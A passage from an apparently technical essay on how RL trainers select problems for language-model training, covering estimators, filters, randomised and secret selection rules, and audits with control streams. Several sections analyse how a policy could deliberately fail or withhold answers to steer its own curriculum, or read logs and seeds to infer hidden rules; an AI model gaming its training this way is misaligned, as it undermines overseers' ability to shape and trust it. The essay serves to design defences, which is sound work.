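3. The policy makes rollouts on the chosen problems, and the trainer updates θ from all their results together.
4. The trainer then updates b_i for each problem it used, slowly and with little forgetting.

The predicted pass rates of problems the policy hasn't tried also change, because they depend on the same θ. Duncun and colleagues compared several estimators on a recorded training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. The rank correlation measures how well an estimator orders problems by difficulty.

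| Estimator | Brier score | Rank correlation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fresh rollouts per problem | 0.073 | 0.95 | 42.8 |
| A separate history for each problem (DPS) | 0.164 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| FADE | 0.118 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| FADE with one speed for ability and difficulty | 0.142 | 0.74 | |
| FADE without shared skills | 0.161 | 0.65 | |

Sharing skills between problems accounts for most of the improvement over separate histories. Fresh rollouts are still much more accurate, but take about 700 times as much compute. When FADE replaced the built-in estimators of four selection or allocation methods, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose by 1.8 to 2.9 points for this model and by 1.3 to 1.8 points for a small Llama model. The comparison is meant to use the same number of rollouts for each method. The stated total is 1.44 million, but the stated schedule of 450 steps, with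 256 problems per step and an average of eight rollouts per problem, comes to 0.92 million.

Duncun and colleagues designed FADE for accuracy and did not test it against manipulation. We can therefore only infer from the equations whether it makes a score harder to influence, and the answer is different for one problem than for many.

Pooling does help for a single problem. Each step estimates 32 abilities from 256 problems, so on average a problem's own results determine at most an eighth of the ability term in its prediction. The difficulty term gives less protection. If we ignore the starting guess, the group from a problem's first visit determines b_i almost entirely, the second group half of it, and the tenth group a tenth. Most problems in a pool of 150,000 get few visits, so one unusual group can still distort a problem's estimated difficulty for hundreds of steps.

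Pooling makes it easier for the policy to influence scores across a whole skill. If the policy does worse on the algebra problems in a batch, the predicted pass rate falls for every algebra problem in the pool. A drop of one unit in log-odds takes a pass rate from 95% to 87.5% and more than doubles p(1−p), even on problems the policy has never attempted. The effect halves in three or four steps once the behaviour stops, but a lasting habit would keep renewing it. If each problem had its own history, the policy would have to fail on each one to get the same result.

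Pooling can also help detect problems that depend on luck. As θ rises, the predicted success rate rises for every problem that needs those skills. The actual success rate on a coin-flip problem doesn't, so its estimated difficulty, b_i, keeps rising to compensate. A trainer could look for problems whose estimated difficulty rises while that of similar problems stays the same.

### Scoring on separate rollouts

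DAPO filters and trains on the same rollouts, so whatever made a group mixed (containing both successes and failures) also enters the update. Suppose the policy solves a problem on every attempt except the 1% that crash. A filter that requires a mixed group of sixteen keeps this problem only when at least one attempt crashes, so the groups it keeps contain 1.08 crashes on average. If the trainer selects the problem using one set of rollouts and trains on another, the average falls to 0.16. A crash can still cause the trainer to select this problem, but that crash doesn't enter the update.

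Separate scoring rollouts don't prevent withholding, and can even remove the penalty for it. If the policy can distinguish scoring rollouts from training rollouts, for example because the prompts or length limits differ, it can fail only where failure has no effect on the update. To avoid this, the trainer can divide the rollouts after the policy has generated them. It could generate sixteen, split them at random into two groups of eight, and use each group to decide whether to train on the other. The policy then can't adjust its behavior to a rollout's role, and a failure may still receive a negative advantage. This takes no extra rollouts, although a score from eight is noisier than one from sixteen.

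A lagged checkpoint separates scoring from training in time. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) trains a proposer to write tasks for agents in simulated homes and apps. It freezes the solver while the proposer learns, and rewards the proposer most when the frozen solver succeeds half the time. It then freezes the proposer and trains the solver on new rollouts. Within each phase, the solver can't respond to the proposer's choices. Anything the solver learned before the freeze, including a habit of failing, still affects the score one phase later, so the lag delays the solver's influence on the score but doesn't remove it. The proposer also has to complete each task itself before submitting it, which rules out impossible tasks.

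Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance*, keep the rollouts frozen but let the policy's current parameters affect the score. The starting policy answers every question before training. At each later stage, the trainer computes the current policy's gradients on those old answers and picks the questions whose gradients best match the gradient on a validation set. The current policy can't change the answers or their rewards, only its gradients on them. Avoiding new rollouts also saves time, since in their setup with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a rollout step takes nearly nine times as long as a gradient computation.

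After 1,000 training steps, this method reached 81.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, against 79.3% for training on all the data. On the harder MATH benchmark, the two scored about the same (59.2% and 59.5%). The method, like a frozen anchor, misses any question that the starting policy always failed, even if that question would be useful later in training.

### Grading the same response twice

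Separating skill from luck takes at least two grades of the same response. Let R₁ and R₂ be two independent grades of a response z, each with average μ(z). Once z is fixed, the two grades have nothing in common but that average, so

Cov(R₁, R₂) = Var(μ(z))

which is the learnable part of the reward variance. The luck is half the average squared difference between the grades. In the game where half the responses win 90% of the time and half win 10%, the average product of two grades is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, and subtracting 0.5² leaves the learnable 0.16. For a coin flip, the covariance is zero.

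A covariance estimated from one group is rough. With sixteen responses to a coin-flip problem, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.065. From this estimate, a trainer could distinguish the coin flip from a problem the policy really solves half the time, where the covariance is 0.25, but not from one it solves 95% of the time, where the covariance is 0.0475. The trainer would have to combine several groups before ranking problems this way.

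For agents, the trainer has to decide what counts as the same response. Replaying the agent's moves in a fresh copy of the environment repeats more of the process than rerunning the tests on a finished patch. On an icy grid, for example, the same moves across the short cut would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. The covariance would be near zero, so relying on the short cut would no longer earn a high score. But if the environment responds differently the second time, an agent that reacts to what it sees would have chosen different moves, so the replay tests a fixed plan rather than the policy.

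Two different checkers can also detect errors that follow a pattern. If their errors are independent, the covariance between their grades is J₁J₂·c(1−c), where J₁ and J₂ are the checkers' Youden indices and c is the true rate of right answers. A checker that rewards a keyword regardless of the answer has J = 0, so its covariance with the other checker would be zero, but grading twice with it would give a high covariance. For the rule-based checker and the model judge in Gupta and Joshi's survey, J₁J₂ is about 0.45. This shrinks every problem's score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change.

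The table sets out which sources of inflation each method addresses.

| Method | Random grading errors | Patterned checker errors | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rollouts | Kept out of the update more often, but still raise the score | No effect | No effect, or cheaper if the policy can tell the rollouts apart |
| Lagged checkpoint | No effect | No effect | Delayed |
| Same checker, twice | Removed on average | No effect | No effect |
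| Two checkers | Removed on average | Removed where the checkers' errors are independent | No effect |

A withheld answer is wrong no matter how many times it is graded, so double grading counts the difference between it and a good answer as learnable. In a sense the difference is learnable, because training can stop the policy from withholding answers.

### Several solvers

Another approach is to measure disagreement between models. *Beyond Uncertainty* rewards a challenger for questions on which three frozen solvers disagree. Each solver gives ten answers, and its most common answer counts as its vote. The disagreement score is the entropy of the three votes, scaled so that it is 0 if all agree, 0.58 for a two-to-one split, and 1 if all three differ. The challenger's reward is half this score plus an uncertainty reward like R-Zero's.

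Two of the three solvers are the trained model at different sampling temperatures, so it supplies two of the three votes and 20 of the 30 answers. The third solver is a Llama model. If all three agree on a question and the trained model then switches to a consistent wrong answer, the combined reward rises from 0 to 0.62 before any penalty for repetition. Replacing one of the trained model's votes with an unrelated model's wouldn't solve this, because one dissenting vote among three still gives a disagreement score of 0.58, compared with 0.14 among ten. Only leaving the trained model out removes its influence entirely, but the score then becomes outdated as the model changes, as any anchor does.

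A challenger can also create disagreement by asking ambiguous questions, which different models may interpret differently. The disagreement score rose from 0.61 to 0.72 over eight batches, which could mean the questions became better or vaguer. The resulting solver averaged 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's on three competition benchmarks and 0.6 points lower on GSM8K. However, it also received an extra round of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Scoring with three solvers took about three times the GPU-hours.

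### A model that predicts variance

*Goldilocks RL* uses a separate network to score questions. This selector, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, predicts the standard deviation of the policy's rewards on each question. The trainer draws eight candidate questions and picks the one with the highest prediction 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. After the policy answers, the trainer adds the result to a store of recent results, which it uses to keep training the selector.

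Mahrooghi and colleagues tested this on more than three million maths problems with five models, the largest having 7 billion parameters. Final accuracy was 2.7 to 4.3 points higher than with plain GRPO on the same eight GPUs, even though the selector occupied one of them. On a smaller collection of about 50,000 problems, where problems repeat more often, a method that keeps a history for each problem scored 38.9% with the largest model, against 36.0% for theirs.

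The selector has its own weights, but it learns about difficulty only from the policy's results. To change one question's score, the policy would have to change its results on many questions that the selector treats as similar. A flaky test that the question's wording doesn't reveal should therefore have little effect on that question's score, since the selector predicts only what is typical of similar questions. A policy habit that affects a whole type of question would also affect the scores of unseen questions of that type, as it would in FADE. The random picks limit this somewhat, because they keep bringing in results on questions the selector rates low. However, they made little difference to the final accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was 44.3% without them and 44.6% with them.

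### Agreement with trusted problems

All these scores measure how uncertain or difficult a problem is, not whether learning from it helps elsewhere. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures that more directly. The current policy generates 16 rollouts for each candidate problem and for each problem in a small, trusted validation set. The trainer scores each candidate by the cosine similarity between its GRPO gradient and the average gradient for the validation set. It then trains on the top-scoring quarter, with 128 rollouts per problem.

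To test how the method handles luck, they replaced the rewards on half the training problems with coin flips. They compared the method with choosing problems at random, choosing problems with pass rates nearest 50%, and a method that compares gradients only within the training set. The last column shows the average accuracy on two sets of competition problems after 100 steps.

| Method | Coin-flip problems among those chosen, at the start | At step 100 | Test accuracy |
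|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 50% | 37.2 |
| Pass rate nearest 50% | 82% | 87% | 15.2 |
| Gradients within the training set | 34% | 48% | 39.1 |
| GradAlign | 18% | 30% | 44.4 |

This is clear experimental evidence that luck can harm a variance score. Choosing problems with pass rates near 50% picked those with random rewards so reliably that it did far worse than choosing at random. GradAlign avoided most of them because the gradient from random rewards has no consistent direction, so it would match the validation gradient only by chance. Grading each response twice should also expose these problems, and it requires only extra grading. GradAlign needs more compute, about 65% extra by Yang and colleagues' estimate, although their formula gives 52%. But it should also reject problems whose checker is consistently wrong, provided the validation set has a better checker.

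Here the same weights produce both gradients, so the policy affects both sides of the comparison. Yet its pass rate matters much less than under p(1−p). Yang and colleagues prove that with 0/1 rewards, the pass rate changes only the length of the expected gradient, which the cosine ignores. Failing half the time instead of one time in twenty would raise the score only by making the measured gradient less noisy. The score would rise much further only if the policy's failures differed from its successes in the same way on the training problem as on the validation problems. That is hard to do by accident, and if it happened, training on the problem would probably be useful.

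A policy can much more easily keep a problem out of training. If it fails every attempt, there is no gradient to compare. If it withholds on only one subject and the validation set doesn't cover that subject, the gradient that would correct the withholding may have little in common with the validation gradient, so the trainer would skip the problems that could fix it. The validation set needn't be large to prevent this. In a separate test on the arithmetic game Countdown, ten validation problems worked almost as well as a hundred, with accuracies of 32.7% and 34.0%, against 10.4% for random selection. But those validation problems all came from the game being trained, and a general-purpose model would need some from every subject where withholding would matter.

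## Does it help to randomise the selection rule or keep it undisclosed?

The countermeasures so far change how a trainer computes the selection score. A trainer can also leave the score alone and pick some problems at random or keep the selection rule secret. Random selection limits how much any learner can influence its curriculum, even by accident, while secrecy matters only for a learner that would act on knowledge of the rule.

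### Mixing in random draws

Suppose a trainer fills each place in a batch by score with probability 1 − e, and otherwise draws uniformly from the whole pool of N problems. If the score alone would give a problem a share S of the places, its actual share is

(1 − e)S + e/N

When the policy changes S, the share changes by only 1 − e times as much as it would without randomisation. With e = 0.2, the policy keeps four fifths of its influence and has to give up 25% more reward for the same effect. Halving its influence would require e = 0.5, which would mean selecting half of every batch without using the score.

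The second term matters more, because the policy cannot push a problem's share below e/N. How much this protects depends on the pool size. A run of 500 steps with 64 places per step makes 6,400 random draws at e = 0.2. In a pool of 1,000 problems, each would be drawn 6.4 times on average, and only about two would never be drawn. In a pool of 10,000, more than half would never be drawn.

Sha and colleagues' frozen anchor could never select 21 of the 76 useful problems. Reserving a fifth of that run's 480 places for random draws would have reached about seven of those 21.

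Visiting a problem doesn't guarantee learning, because the group may give no learning signal, but it does update the trainer's record. If the problem's score was low only because the estimate was old or mistaken, one visit may be enough to bring the problem back into selection.

### Hard cut-offs and graded rules

A hard cut-off accepts every problem on one side of a threshold and none on the other, while a graded rule raises the chance of selection gradually. But a trainer estimates pass rates from a handful of rollouts, so sampling error makes the chance of selection change gradually even under a hard cut-off. A tiny change in the true pass rate near the threshold therefore has only a small effect on selection, which makes hard cut-offs harder to exploit than they might seem.

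The table compares three rules for groups of sixteen by how many percentage points of selection probability a policy gains for each point of pass rate it gives up.

| Rule | At a pass rate of 95% | At the steepest point above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any mixed group, as in DAPO | 7.4 | 16 (near 100%) |
| Keep groups with 5 to 11 successes, as in VCRL | 0.08 | 3.6 (near 73%) |
| Keep a problem with probability 4p(1−p) | 3.6 | 4 (near 100%) |

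The mixed-group filter is by far the easiest to influence. VCRL's band is also a hard rule, but under it the policy gains almost nothing from a small drop on a nearly mastered problem. The band sharpens as each estimate uses more rollouts, and its steepest slope roughly doubles at 64. Replacing the mixed-group filter with the graded rule cuts the steepest slope by three quarters, while mixing in random draws at e = 0.2 cuts it by only a fifth. The shape of the rule therefore matters more than a modest amount of random mixing.

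Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, explain why the slope matters. In one of their examples, half of all applicants are qualified and show a high mark. The rest show a low mark but can fake a high one with effort equal to half the value of acceptance. If a judge accepts only high marks, everyone unqualified fakes one and the judge is right half the time. No other rule without randomness does better. If the judge also accepts low marks half the time, the gain from faking only equals the effort, so nobody fakes and the judge is right 75% of the time. More generally, they prove that for one-dimensional features, when the judge also counts the effort that qualified people waste, there is always an optimal rule under which nobody gains by faking.

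The same condition applies to a policy with a preference about which problems it trains on. If training on a problem is worth V to the policy, in units of reward per rollout, it cannot gain by lowering its pass rate as long as V times the rule's steepest slope is at most 1. That allows a V of up to 0.06 under the mixed-group filter, 0.28 under the band and 0.25 under the graded rule. An ordinary policy has no such preference. The condition fails for a challenger because it loses nothing by writing a vague question, so only a completely flat rule would remove its incentive to write one.

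Braverman and Garg also found that a random rule works only if the judge commits to it, because once nobody fakes, the judge can do better by switching to a sharp cut-off. A trainer faces a similar temptation, since random draws look like wasted compute whenever the scores seem to be working.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), which proposes a graded sampler, points out that how a trainer samples problems changes the training objective even when the advantages stay the same, which is another reason to choose the rule with care. Mixing in uniform draws moves the objective back towards average performance on the whole pool.

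### Trainers that already use chance

Several methods already select at random to improve efficiency. *LEEPS* (2026) describes the choice in such methods between problems that were informative before and those whose value is uncertain.

GRESO, which Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Act Only When It Pays*, skips problems before the policy attempts them. If a problem's last z groups were all silent, GRESO skips it with probability

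1 − b^z

where b is a base probability of trying it again. With b = 0.5, the chance of another try is 50% after one silent group, 25% after two and 3% after five. Zheng and colleagues chose this over deleting the problems because about 20% of those that had once been silent later became useful. On a 7-billion-parameter model, GRESO needed 6.3 million rollouts where DAPO's filter needed 13.1 million, with almost the same average accuracy (57.5% and 57.8%).

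GRESO's randomness gives less protection than a fixed floor, because the chance of retrying a problem keeps shrinking for as long as the policy keeps failing it. A flaky problem that always gives mixed groups has z = 0, so GRESO never skips it. GRESO also adjusts b during training, with separate values for problems that are always solved and always failed. It lowers b for the failed ones by one percentage point whenever they exceed their target of 16.7% of the rollouts. A policy that fails many problems can therefore reduce the chance of a retry for every other problem it has been failing. A trainer could fix this by setting a minimum chance of a retry.

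MoPPS, from Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, uses posterior sampling. It works as follows:

1. For each problem, the trainer keeps a Beta distribution over the pass rate, starting from a uniform one.
2. At each step, it draws one random pass rate from each candidate's distribution.
3. It trains on the problems whose draws fall closest to 0.5.
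4. It adds the new successes and failures to those problems' distributions, after shrinking the old evidence by a factor λ.

The random draws in step 2 soften the hard cut-off in step 3. A draw lands between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability 20% for an untried problem, 47% for one the policy solved in four of eight attempts, and 1% for one it solved in all eight. If the policy keeps solving the problem, the probability falls to about 1 in 6,000 with λ = 0.5, and further if λ is higher. The trainer discounts old evidence only for problems it has just used, so a problem that isn't selected keeps its old estimate. Randomness meant for exploration shrinks as estimates become more certain, so it can't replace a floor on the selection probability, which has to hold even when a confident estimate is wrong.

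MoPPS is efficient, though. In Qu and colleagues' tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it averaged 51.8% on five maths benchmarks, against 48.6% for random selection with the same 737,000 rollouts. DAPO's filter reached 52.0% but used four times as many rollouts. In a separate test, the hard cut-off and drawing from a band of predicted pass rates both beat random selection, and the hard cut-off did better of the two.

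A trainer can also set a floor without randomness. DEPO, described in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), selects the highest-scoring problems and reserves a quota for those it has used least. In Sha and colleagues' frozen run, a quota of 96 places could have reached up to 16 of the 21 lost problems, compared with seven for random draws, because fewer places would have gone to problems already in use. However, random draws also provide a fair comparison sample.

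### The cost in silent groups

Sha and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much mixing in random selection would increase the number of silent groups. In the first ten steps, 13.8% of groups were silent with their full method and 37.9% with random selection. If the random share is e = 0.2, the expected proportion is 0.8 × 13.8 + 0.2 × 37.9 = 18.6%, or about 15 of 80 groups instead of 11. At e = 0.5, about 21 groups would be silent.

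Random selection wastes more rollouts as the policy masters more of the pool. Late in one of Zheng and colleagues' runs, only about 20% of unfiltered problems gave mixed groups, while GRESO kept the share above 70%. Replacing a fifth of GRESO's choices with uniform draws would lower the share from 70% to about 60%, so the trainer would need about 17% more rollouts to get the same number of mixed groups.

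These estimates exclude any improvement the extra information makes to the scores. Early in a run, selection from past results may save nothing anyway. In Sha and colleagues' trainer, MoPPS and GRESO produced slightly more silent groups than random selection over the first ten steps (42.5% and 41.3%), probably because 80 groups spread over 250 problems provide little history to learn from.

### When hiding a rule helps

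Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that exam candidates have to study a whole subject if they can't tell which part will be tested. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when this kind of uncertainty prevents gaming. In their model, an employer wants a worker to balance two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier. Under a fixed pay formula, the worker leans towards the easier task. The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and reveal only after the work is done which one a coin toss picked. A worker who dislikes risk then balances the two tasks to insure against either outcome.

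The coin toss also makes the worker's pay riskier, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better if the worker has no private knowledge, if the worker dislikes risk too little for the coin toss to produce effort on both tasks, or if the employer has too little need for balance. The coin toss does better when the worker only slightly prefers one task, when the worker strongly dislikes risk and performance measures are precise, or when spreading risk across the two measures would bring little benefit.

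The second of the three failure conditions is a serious problem for applying this to models, because reinforcement learning maximises average reward and so makes a learner roughly indifferent to risk. A challenger rewarded with one of two scores, picked by a coin toss, has the same expected reward as one rewarded with their average. Hiding the toss therefore does little more than averaging the scores would, and it adds noise to the updates.

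*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows how secrecy can backfire. In its example, a bank uses a rule designed to withstand gaming but keeps it secret, so loan applicants guess the rule from other people's results and adjust their applications to the guess. The *price of opacity* is the bank's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public.

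Secrecy changes the outcome for some share of applicants. It can improve the bank's decisions only for those the public rule would have got wrong, so the gain is at most the public rule's error rate. Every other changed outcome is a new error. Secrecy therefore increases the bank's overall error rate whenever the share is more than twice the public rule's error rate. When the share is smaller, secrecy may help or harm.

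On 20,222 real loan requests with simulated gaming, secrecy reduced accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few examples, and by about 4 when they had seen 4,096. The loss arises because the bank has set a stricter approval threshold on the assumption that qualified applicants will adjust correctly. A trainer doesn't want the policy to adjust to the selection rule at all, so this harm mostly doesn't apply to training. It could apply if the trainer had tuned the rule to an expected amount of manipulation.

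A selection rule can be partly disclosed. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives cases where revealing part of a rule is best, because it helps qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to do so. For example, a firm might say that its interviews cover binary trees without revealing the questions. Finding the best partial disclosure is computationally intractable in general.

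| What stays hidden | Helps when | Harms or fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Only the outcome of a random draw, in a rule that removes the gain from faking | Faking has a cost and the judge commits to the rule | The judge can switch to a sharp cut-off later |
| Which of two announced formulas applies | The agent dislikes risk and has private knowledge, and the designer needs balance | Any of these is missing or too weak |
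| The whole rule | Mistaken guesses happen to correct the rule's own errors | The rule relies on people responding correctly |
| Part of the rule | The disclosed part helps mainly those who deserve to pass | It helps the others just as much |

### Missing questions on purpose

Computerised adaptive tests are the closest human case. The computer estimates a candidate's ability after each answer and picks the next question to match. Early answers can therefore strongly affect which questions follow (*A Robust Parameter Estimation Method for Addressing Aberrant Responses*, 2026). The best-known trick, attributed to Howard Wainer, is to answer wrongly on purpose, receive easy questions, and correct the answers at the end if the test allows changes.

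Deliberately answering questions wrongly on an adaptive test and then correcting them doesn't reliably raise a candidate's score. Gershon and Bergstrom (1995), in *CAT and Test-Wiseness*, considered a candidate who fails all 30 questions and then corrects them. The gain is at most 0.2 logits, roughly the difference between a 50% and a 55% chance of answering a question correctly. Able candidates lose, because a perfect score on easy questions is weak evidence of high ability, and for other candidates a single mistake usually cancels the gain. Vispoel, Rocklin and colleagues (1999), in *Can Examinees Use a Review Option to Obtain Positively Biased Ability Estimates*, found both inflated and deflated results in simulations and live tests, depending partly on the candidate's ability and on the method of estimating it.

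*Comparison of Algorithms that Allow Item Review in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2018) simulated 10,000 candidates taking a 30-question test. The results below are in standard deviations of ability.

| Strategy and review rule | Average inflation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers, no review | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All wrong first, free review | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Random answers first, free review | 0.21 | 0.82 |
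| All wrong first, review only within blocks of five | 0.00 | 0.23 |

When review was unrestricted, deliberately giving wrong answers and changing them later raised scores on average but made individual results unpredictable. Allowing review only within short blocks removed the gain. The trick depends on being able to take back the wrong answers, and a policy has a similar opportunity when its scoring rollouts are never used in an update.

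Cui and colleagues' test also used chance, drawing each question at random from the 25 most informative ones and giving no question to more than a fifth of candidates. Some simulated candidates still exploited the rule by treating an easier next question as a sign that their last answer was wrong, and they gained about 0.05 on average. The study didn't include a version without the random draws, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

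Test designers limit how often each question appears mainly to stop people from memorising and sharing it, but adding a random limit to a sharp selection rule may not be enough. Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, compared three methods and found that the most vulnerable to organised theft was the one that picks the most informative question and then applies a random exposure limit. A similar cap would still be useful in training because it limits how much of the curriculum one flaky problem can take up, whatever its score.

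### Would a secret rule work on a model?

Keeping the selection rule secret doesn't prevent accidental score increases, since a crash or a flaky test raises a score whether or not the policy knows the rule. It also does little against challengers, because their reward depends on the score and training teaches them what raises it, even if nobody tells them the formula.

That leaves a policy that understands its training and wants to influence it. It could know the usual rules from published papers in its pretraining data. Learning a secret rule from its effects would be harder, because a policy normally sees one problem at a time and has no record of earlier batches. But bank customers try to work out lending rules without access to the lender's code, and Ghalme and colleagues describe a project in Germany that collected people's credit scores to reverse-engineer a secret formula. An agent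 that can read training logs would find it easier to work out the rule.

A policy can also inflate its score without the exact rule, because a pass rate of 50% scores high under any of the usual variance rules. On a problem it can solve 95% of the time, dropping to 50% sacrifices about five times as much reward as getting past a known mixed-group filter nine times out of ten, so secrecy does increase the reward a policy loses by inflating its score. But secrecy doesn't stop a policy from keeping a problem out of training, because failing every attempt works under all of these rules.

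However, outsiders cannot easily check a secret rule. Rutherford and colleagues could find the flaw in popular regret scores because those methods were public. Secrecy also matters less when the rule is robust. The Kenyan phone experiment showed this for rules adjusted to account for manipulation.

### A public rule with secret draws

A trainer can publish the selection rule and still get much of the benefit of secrecy by hiding the random draws until they have taken effect. The score, the value of e and the code can all be public. The draws decide which places in a batch are filled without using the score, which rollouts are used for scoring and which for training, and which responses are graded a second time. Even a policy with full information about the procedure can't predict which of its failures will go unpenalised. This protection doesn't require the policy to be risk-averse.

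Publishing the rule also lets the lab commit to it. Before a run, the lab could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the random seed (the number that generates all the draws), then reveal the seed afterwards. With the run's logs, reviewers could then reproduce the draws and check whether the lab had lowered e partway through. The policy must not have access to the seed until then. If a coding agent works on the same machines as its trainer, it would be safer to generate the draws on a separate machine after the rollouts have finished.

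## How can selected data be audited against the data left out?

Random draws limit a learner's influence on its curriculum and give the trainer a sample to compare the selected problems with. Some faults can't be detected from the selected data alone. In Sha and colleagues' experiment, the frozen anchor kept 21 useful problems out of training for a whole run. They could see the mistake only because they had separately measured pass rates on all 250 problems.

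### Outcomes only where the rule looked

*The Selective Labels Problem* describes the same difficulty in bail decisions. If a judge detains a defendant, the court never learns whether they would have returned, and judges don't release defendants at random. A model that predicts well for released defendants may therefore predict badly for those detained. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is supposed to improve.

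In training, the amount of missing data depends on the selection method. DAPO and RAGEN-2 generate rollouts on every candidate problem before discarding some, so the trainer has results for the discarded problems and only needs to save those results. MoPPS, GRESO and ThinkPrior predict which problems will be useful, and the policy never attempts the others. Neither approach shows what the policy would have learned from the problems left out.

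Statistical corrections can fill some of the gap, but only if selection depends solely on recorded information and every kind of case has some real chance of being selected. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) assumes both conditions to get exact estimates. The first is easier to meet in training than in court, because a judge may react to something that never enters the file, while a program that picks training problems can log everything it used. The second fails under any rule that never picks certain problems. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail even when the decision-maker used no unrecorded information.

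### Drawing a control stream

A *control stream* is a set of problems that the trainer draws at random, regardless of score, and keeps for comparison with the selected ones. The random draws described earlier can serve as one if the trainer handles them as follows:

1. Before applying the selection rule, the trainer fills a fixed share of the batch with uniform draws from the whole pool, including problems that the rule has stopped using.
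2. The control problems get the same prompts, group size, time limits and checker as the selected ones, and their rollouts enter the update in the same way.
3. The trainer keeps every result, including the silent groups.
4. For each problem in the batch, the trainer logs the stream it came from, its score, and its probability of selection.

The second step matters because small differences in set-up can look like differences in behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, changing resource limits alone changed the rate of infrastructure errors. A control stream that ran under looser limits would show a higher pass rate even if the policy behaved identically in both streams.

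Some training systems already reserve part of each batch in a similar way. *DeliveryGym* (2026), an environment for agents that plan over long tasks, draws 30% of its accepted groups from a base distribution and 70% from task families that target particular skills. A base share of accepted groups is enough for an audit only if acceptance doesn't depend on the rewards. If the trainer drops silent groups before counting, the base share becomes a selected sample too.

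*UI-Mate* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, divides each batch between tasks that follow the distribution of the whole corpus and tasks from areas where the agent is weak. It does this for coverage, and no task appears in both parts. An auditor who copies this design should draw the random sample of the corpus first, because a sample drawn after the weak-area tasks are removed would under-represent the tasks that the selection rule favours.

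### Reweighting by selection probability

With logged probabilities, a trainer can also use the selected data to estimate results for the whole pool. Each result counts in inverse proportion to how often the trainer was expected to pick that problem:

estimated pool average = (1/N) × sum of (result ÷ expected number of selections)

Suppose a pool has 1,000 problems and the selection rule favours 100 of them. A batch has 50 places, of which 40 go to the favoured problems and 10 to uniform draws from the whole pool. Each favoured problem is then selected 0.41 times per batch on average, and each other problem 0.01 times. If the policy solves favoured problems 50% of the time and the others 90% of the time, its average solve rate is about 57% in the batch but 86% over the pool. Weighting each result by the inverse of its problem's expected number of selections recovers the 86% on average.

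Reweighting gives only an imprecise estimate for the full pool. The batch contains about nine problems that the rule doesn't favour, and those nine carry 90% of the total weight. The 50 results are therefore worth about as much as 11 from a simple random sample, and the control stream alone supplies 10. Reweighting can't replace a control stream, because without the random draws the other 900 problems would never be selected and there would be no results from them to reweight.

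Some curricula already track selection probabilities for their own updates. *VideoGym* (2026), an environment for agents that work with long videos, divides the feedback on each type of task by the probability of proposing that type. It also mixes in exploration so that every type stays reachable. It caps the error rate before dividing, which stops a rarely proposed type from dominating an update but makes all types above the cap look equally hard. In ACTOR-CURATOR, Gu and colleagues draw 2,048 candidate problems and then pick 256 to train on. To audit a two-stage process like this, an auditor needs both the probability that a problem becomes a candidate and the probability that a candidate is selected.

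### The 15% that is really 5%

The most natural audit, which is to generate fresh rollouts on selected problems and compare the new pass rates with the original ones, will show a discrepancy even if nothing is wrong.

Take a problem with a true pass rate of 5%, groups of eight, and a filter that keeps only mixed groups. A group that passes the filter has at least one success, so its observed pass rate is at least 12.5%. The average over kept groups is

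(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1−p)^G)

which is 14.9% for this problem. On fresh rollouts, the average falls back to 5%. The policy hasn't changed, and the filter has simply removed the groups with no successes.

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that, among mixed groups, the observed pass rate is too high on average for problems with a true pass rate below 50% and too low for those above 50%, while the average over all groups is correct. They focus on training, where this bias gives right answers to hard problems too little credit, but for an auditor the bias on easy problems is more dangerous.

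| True pass rate | Average in kept groups of 8 | Average in kept groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 79.4% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 91.1% |

A problem that the policy solves 95% of the time has a measured solve rate of 85% when the filter keeps it and 95% on fresh rollouts. A policy that deliberately failed during scoring and recovered afterwards would produce the same pattern, so an auditor must not treat it as proof of manipulation.

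Ranking by variance has the same effect. If a policy can solve each of 1,000 problems 80% of the time and makes eight rollouts on each, about 46 problems will show exactly four successes and get the highest score. Fresh rollouts on those 46 will average 80% success, so the estimated variance, p(1−p), will drop from 0.25 to 0.16.

The auditor can avoid this bias by comparing averages over all scored groups before any filtering. Alternatively, the trainer can select on one half of the rollouts and measure on the other half. In either case, the fresh rollouts should come from the same checkpoint as the scoring rollouts, since an update in between may have taught the policy to solve the problem.

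### Which comparisons to make

Three comparisons cover most of the faults that could inflate a score.

| Comparison | What it could reveal | What to rule out first |
|---|---|---|
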